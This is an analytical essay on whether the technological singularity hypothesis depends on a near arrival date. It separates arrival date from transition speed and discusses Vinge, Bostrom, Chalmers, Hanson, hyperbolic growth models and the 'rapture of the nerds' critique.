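| A century in a decade, through human-level AI | Probably not | Yes, if the AI is also fast | No |

The 1958 wording does not require superhuman intelligence, only that accelerating technology bring human affairs to a point beyond which they cannot go on as before. In at least two of these cases, technology would do that with minds no better than human.

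Under Vinge's wording, superhuman intelligence is necessary because he made it the essence of the singularity. A world of ems (emulated human brains) would not refute him, because he could call the ems weakly superhuman or say that the singularity will come only when they build something better than themselves. We would learn nothing from either answer about how strange the em world would be for the people outside it.

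In the growth models, runaway progress seems to require thinkers that people can manufacture, but they don't have to be smarter than humans. Population growth and new ideas reinforced each other for thousands of years, until people stopped having more children as they got richer. Ems and human-level AI would both restart this feedback loop, because money can buy more of them. Nanotechnology would not, which is why Bostrom's example stalls.

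## Does the hypothesis need a near date?

Hanson thinks the age of ems might be over in a year or two, and he could think so whether it began in 2040 or in 2440. The arrival date is when such a change begins, and the transition speed is how quickly it then happens. People easily confuse the two because "near", "soon" and "sudden" can describe either. Vinge makes a prediction about each in the abstract of his 1993 paper, which Bostrom quotes in his history of transhumanism. He predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which concerns the arrival date, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended," which concerns the transition speed.

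### Hard and soft takeoffs

Vinge's 2003 distinction between hard and soft takeoffs concerns only the speed of the transition. A hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours, or roughly two weeks, while a soft one lasts decades or more than a century. He shortened both in his 2005 talk, where a hard takeoff lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, while a soft one lasts "years" and people might argue about when it began and ended. A six-month transition fits neither description very well.

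Vinge thought the distinction between a hard and a soft takeoff mattered for planning. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, which people can hardly control once it has started. His worst case was an arms race between two states with separate secret projects, in which the equivalent of decades of human spying took place in the last few hours. A soft takeoff would leave time to experiment and reconsider. In 2005 he saw many reasons for hope if the takeoff was soft but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

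Vinge still thought a hard takeoff was possible. In a 2008 essay quoted by Gizmodo, he imagines a research group trying variations on a theory until one works and transforms the world in hours. To support this, he cites the Slammer worm, a malicious program that infected most of the internet's vulnerable computers within about ten minutes in 2003, and the rise of humans, who could change things far faster than other animals.

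Neither ground supports a transition within hours very well. Slammer copied itself onto existing machines, so it shows how fast a program can spread, not how fast anyone can design a better one. Humans were quick compared with natural selection, but our species existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone built a city.

Hanson argues in *When Is "Soon"?* that calling a development "soon" means little unless one compares it with some other process that matters. If a doctor tells him he will die of cancer soon, he wants to know whether he will die before somebody finds a cure, or before his children grow up. He might not mind the cancer going ten times faster if everything else went a hundred times faster. Likewise, 300 years could contain as much change as the last 100,000, but if lives and generations sped up too, each generation might get on with the next about as well as generations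 do now. The dangerous case is when a single machine speeds up while everyone around it continues at the old pace.

The arrival date and the transition speed are logically independent, but the date may affect the speed. Vinge expected programmers to make many false starts, so the hardware might be more than powerful enough by the time the software worked. Suppose that computers match the brain in 2030 and double in power every two years, but nobody finds the right program until 2050. The best computers would then be about a thousand times as powerful as a brain, so the first humanlike program could think a thousand times as fast as a person on its first day, or run as a thousand copies. In this example, a late arrival makes a hard takeoff more likely.

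### Four imagined cases

Suppose a self-improving machine becomes far more intelligent than any human, either in 2030 or in 2500. In each case, it transforms the world either within a year or over the course of a century.

All four cases end human affairs as we know them, which is most of what Ulam's 1958 remark describes. The slow cases are less certain to qualify because people would have time to get used to the change, as they did with the Industrial Revolution. But Ulam refers to "the history of the race", and a century is short on that scale.

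Vinge would count all four. In 1993 he wrote that the singularity would "probably" be faster than any earlier technical revolution, so he expected speed but did not include it in the word's meaning. In 2003 he asked whether the singularity would come as a hard or a soft takeoff, which makes sense only if a soft takeoff is also a singularity.

Others are stricter about speed. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Max More wrote that large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and that this would be rapid by historical standards but not "a discontinuous singularity". The narrower hypothesis that Bostrom described in 2005 specifies the speed but leaves the date open, since it is that self-improving AI will "at some point" bring radical changes "within a very short time span".

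| Arrival | Transition | The 1958 remark | Vinge | Bostrom's narrower hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | One year | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 2030 | A century | Arguably | Yes | No |
| 2500 | One year | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 2500 | A century | Arguably | Yes | No |

The answers sometimes depend on the speed of the transition but never on its arrival date. However, the 2012 description by Eden and colleagues places the event before the middle of this century, so it would count the one-year upheaval of 2030 as a singularity but exclude the identical upheaval of 2500.

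### Careful versions without a near date

Chalmers puts time limits into his argument but makes them generous. He concludes that there will be superintelligence "before too long", by which he means a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He stipulates what his phrases mean:

- Human-level AI will come "before long", which means within centuries.
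- AI that is more intelligent than any human will come "soon after", which means within decades.
- Superintelligence will come "soon after" that, again within decades.

The total is still roughly "within centuries", with perhaps an extra century. Chalmers says the precise values are not too important. He chose centuries to keep the prediction "conservative rather than radical" but close enough for the conclusion to be interesting. In 2010 he would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

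The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) takes these limits to mean that superintelligence will not arrive within the lifetime of anyone alive today, unless people find ways to extend life dramatically. He misreads "within centuries", which sets only a latest date and so allows superintelligence to arrive within current lifetimes.

Longer time limits make the argument easier to defend. When the engineer Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was far from human level, Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on forecasts of years or decades but hardly on one of centuries. Another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, thought the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers answered with "seat-of-the-pants estimates" that allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its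 surroundings.

Bostrom gives no time limit for the first step, human-level AI. In 2009, in answer to a question about what will change everything, he wrote that it might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. He thought people were probably not in a position to know which, and should give each possibility some real weight. He then stated "the singularity hypothesis", in which a machine improves itself, each round goes faster than the last, and radical superintelligence follows within "weeks, hours". He introduced this with the words "However long it takes", so his account of the transition did not depend on its date.

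Other writers keep a date but make it less definite. In a chapter for the 2012 volume by Eden and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon claimed only a substantial chance of human-level AI this century. Vinge (2010) wrote in *The Technological Singularity* that it "seems plausible" that people can create or become creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual dimension "in the fairly near future". "Seems plausible" applies to the date as well, and he would presumably have used the same name for the event if it came later.

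### Does the argument need any time limit?

Hanson once told Chalmers that his conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because ordinary progress would lead to the same result without an intelligence explosion. Average scores on intelligence tests have been rising by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and human culture keeps adding to what people can do. Given enough time, these trends might produce minds as far above ours as ours are above a mouse's.

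Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the "crucial temporal element". A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which would make the average person brilliant but nowhere near superintelligent. Hanson expected growth to speed up, but Chalmers complained that Hanson gave no argument for so large an increase. Hanson's main evidence for a speed-up is a thin record of two earlier jumps in growth.

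Chalmers is right that a hypothesis with no time limit of any kind would hardly differ from a belief in progress. But a limit on how long the transition takes is enough to separate them. If a machine went from human level to superintelligence in a year, that would be clearly different from the Flynn effect, the gradual rise in IQ scores across generations, whether it happened in 2030 or 2500.

### The date inside the formula

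One argument for keeping the date comes from hyperbolic growth. A hyperbolic growth formula has to include the date at which the quantity becomes infinite, which is 2026.87 in von Foerster's formula for population. Anyone who believes that a quantity is growing hyperbolically therefore has to believe in a singularity on some date.

The formula also explains why such dates are often near. In the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^k, with k above 1, the current growth rate is g = a·x^(k−1). Putting this into the expression for the critical date gives

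years left = 1 / ((k − 1) × g)

With k = 2, a quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year reaches its singularity in 50 years. In 1960 von Foerster's curve was rising by about 1.5 per cent a year, which put the singularity 67 years away, in 2026 or 2027. In the year 1, the same curve was rising by only about 0.05 per cent a year. A Roman who had discovered the law then would have held the same hypothesis as von Foerster, but could not have called the date near, because it was some 2,000 years away.

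A lower exponent also makes the date later. If k is 1.1 and growth is now 2 per cent a year, the date is 500 years away. So a hyperbolic model implies a date, but the date is near only when growth is already fast and the exponent is well above 1.

Many versions of the singularity do not involve a hyperbolic trend in history. In Yudkowsky's example of machines that double their own speed, the series of doublings reaches its limit four years after human-level AI arrives, so if that AI arrives in 2500, the limit is in 2504. Chalmers also counts the time to the limit from the arrival of human-level AI.

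### What "approaching" implies

Ulam's word "approaching" might be used to defend the near date, but it does not specify the next few decades. It suggests that the singularity is not very far away, and perhaps rules out one a million years from now. How near something must be, though, depends on the timescale. A ship halfway across an ocean is approaching land, although it will not arrive for a week. Ulam was talking about the history of the human race, which is about 300,000 years long if it includes everyone of our species. When he made the remark in 1958, the year 2500 was 542 years away, or less than 0.2 per cent of that history.

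### Refuting a claim without a deadline

Waiting can never disprove a prediction that people will one day create superhuman intelligence. Chalmers's "within centuries" could be proved false, but not in his lifetime or his readers'. A forecast for 2030 can be checked in 2030, which is a good reason to prefer forecasts with dates.

Testability is a weaker reason to make a near date part of the hypothesis, because there are other ways to test it. Bostrom's claim about weeks or hours could be refuted once there is a human-level machine that can improve itself. If ten years of self-improvement then produced only modest gains, his version would be wrong, whatever the century. Researchers can also test some of the premises before any such machine exists, for example by measuring how much harder each improvement in AI is than the last.

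Vinge suggested signs that people could look for in any decade. If the singularity were not going to happen, he expected large software projects to keep failing, demand for hardware to fall behind Moore's law, and software to be too poor to support radical research on new hardware. These signs are vaguer than a date, since some large software projects always fail, but unlike a date, they concern the reasons for expecting a singularity.

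### A reason to act now

A near date matters most for what people should do. Someone alive today has little reason to prepare for an upheaval in 2500, but one in 2030 could determine how their children live. Vinge wrote that, for all his optimism about technology, he would be more comfortable regarding the same events "from one thousand years' remove … instead of 20."

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in a few years to bring one consequential decision after another, many of them hard to reverse. These include decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. If each decision needs years of thought and the transition takes only a few years, people have to do much of the thinking beforehand, and the arrival date determines when they need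 to start.

Even so, a reason to act now requires only a chance that the singularity is near, not a forecast that it is. Chalmers argued that if there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. Bostrom's uncertainty leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the next two decades, 40 per cent to the rest of the century and 40 per cent to later centuries. That person thinks a near date is improbable but still has reason to prepare for one, just as most people insure their houses against much less likely events.

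The size of the chance matters, and so does whether early work would help. Chalmers admitted that thinking now might not improve the outcome much, but said nobody could judge this without first thinking about it a good deal. His argument is a good reason for a hundred people to study the question, but it would not by itself justify reorganising an economy.

None of this makes a near singularity more likely. An asteroid due in 2030 is more urgent than one due in 2500, but astronomers have to measure an orbit to establish either date. Likewise, the urgency of a near singularity follows from its forecast date and is not evidence for that date. A writer who wants attention may scrutinize a date within readers' lifetimes too little because it is so useful.

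Dates can also be goals. In 1998 Yudkowsky, who then wanted a singularity as soon as possible, had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005". He said this was "a target date", not a prediction, so when 2005 passed he had missed a deadline but the date on the shirts was not a failed forecast. His actual guess at the time matched Vinge's range.

### The rapture of the nerds

Critics often say that people believe in a near singularity for the same reasons others have believed that the world would soon end. In *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008), Glenn Zorpette opened a special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with the nickname "the rapture of the geeks". The rapture, in some Christian teaching, is the moment when believers are taken up to heaven. In the same issue, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) complained that the idea's "bold incredibility pushes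 aside incredulity", so that people don't apply ordinary doubt to a claim too large to picture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* summed up Kurzweil's 2045 as the year we achieve "the dreams of the ancient religions", including eternal life.

Sympathetic writers had made the comparison much earlier. In the 1998 discussion, David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill instead of prayer. His other examples were Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, nuclear power that would be too cheap to meter, and the space colonies proposed in the 1970s. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society. Damien Broderick, whose book on the singularity calls it "the Spike", described a date between 2020 and 2050 as "a profoundly suspect suggestion". He regretted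 that it fell so close to the dates favoured by the superstitious, who were then looking forward to the year 2000.

The comparison has some force as an argument from past experience. People have often expected a complete transformation within their own lifetimes, for religious and secular reasons, and it has not come. Someone who knows only that a new prediction is of this kind should start out doubtful. The comparison is also a reason not to rely on a believer's confidence.

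It has less force against a believer's arguments. Brin listed all those failed hopes and then wrote that he believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity", because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". That is a clear case of wishful thinking, but it isn't evidence for or against his conclusion. Judging that conclusion requires looking at computers and research, as it would if he had dreaded the singularity.

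Hoping for something and expecting it soon do not always go together. Vinge at least partly dreaded the singularity, yet his date for it was nearer than Kurzweil's. Benjamin Franklin wished that somebody could embalm him in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and revive him a century later, so that he could see what had become of America. But as Bostrom recounts, Franklin thought he probably lived in "a century too little advanced" for this.

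The most openly religious version of the idea places the event far in the future. Bostrom traces this version to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who thought evolution was moving towards a global consciousness, and to the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler proposed that an advanced civilisation might carry out infinitely many computations in the final moments of a collapsing universe, billions of years from now. The religious flavour seems to come more from the promise of eternal life and the claim that nobody can know what lies beyond than from the date. Broderick quotes Anders Sandberg's complaint that many discussions stop at "we cannot predict anything", just as believers stop at the will of God. A near date alone does not make a prediction religious; astronomers, for example, expect Halley's comet to return in 2061.

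When people asked Vinge whether the singularity was a "Rapture of the Nerds", he pointed to Digital Gaia, one of his routes to it, in which nearly every object contains networked sensors and processors. He said that if this resembled any religion, it would be animism, the belief that ordinary objects have spirits, rather than an apocalyptic religion. He concluded that there are "religious analogies in all directions" because technology now touches the deepest questions about mind. This answers the comparison well by showing how easy it is to find religious parallels, but it gives no reason to accept his dates.

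Broderick thought the subject needed "hard thinking and public dialogue" instead of reverence. He warned that if people put off the analysis because the idea seemed too frightening or too silly, they could lose their chance to influence what happened.

### What a missed date refutes

If nobody has created a superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030, Vinge's forecast will have failed, though he allowed for that possibility by saying only that he would be surprised.

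The miss would point to different errors in his method depending on its cause. If computers had stopped improving, he would have been wrong to extend the hardware trend. If they had become far more powerful than brains but still could not think like people, the trend would have held, and his mistake would have been to infer intelligence from hardware. Repeated misses of the same kind would be a good reason to give up the method.

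Another commentator in 1998, Alexander Chislenko, thought this kind of method was unreliable from the start. He wrote that people had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed, moving on as each curve slowed. In his view, people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Von Foerster's curve supports his point. But the flattening of earlier curves does not show when the present one will flatten, and computing has grown for decades since he wrote.

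The effect of a missed date on the hypothesis depends on how much of a person's confidence in it rested on that date. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that people will eventually create superhuman intelligence. The table shows how confident they should be if 2030 passes without it and nothing else has changed.

| Chance of arrival by 2030, if it ever arrives | Confidence that it will ever arrive, after a miss |
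|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 17% |

In the middle row, for example, the chance of a late arrival was 40 per cent and the chance of no arrival was 20 per cent, so once an early arrival is ruled out, the chance of a late one rises to two-thirds. Someone who expected a wide range of dates loses almost no confidence that it will happen, but someone who was nearly certain of 2030 has to give up most of their belief. People who stay just as confident after a missed date and choose a later year are not updating as they should.

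These figures concern only whether superhuman intelligence will arrive. A missed date does not count against the claim that its arrival would end human affairs as we know them, because nobody has yet seen it arrive.

In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge imagined humankind surviving the twenty-first century and coming out of an "Age of Failed Dreams". He then drew diagrams of a human era stretching tens of thousands of years into the future. People in such an era would have had far more than the thirty years he had forecast to build a superhuman mind. Their failure to do so would count against the hypothesis in a way that reaching 2031 without one could not.
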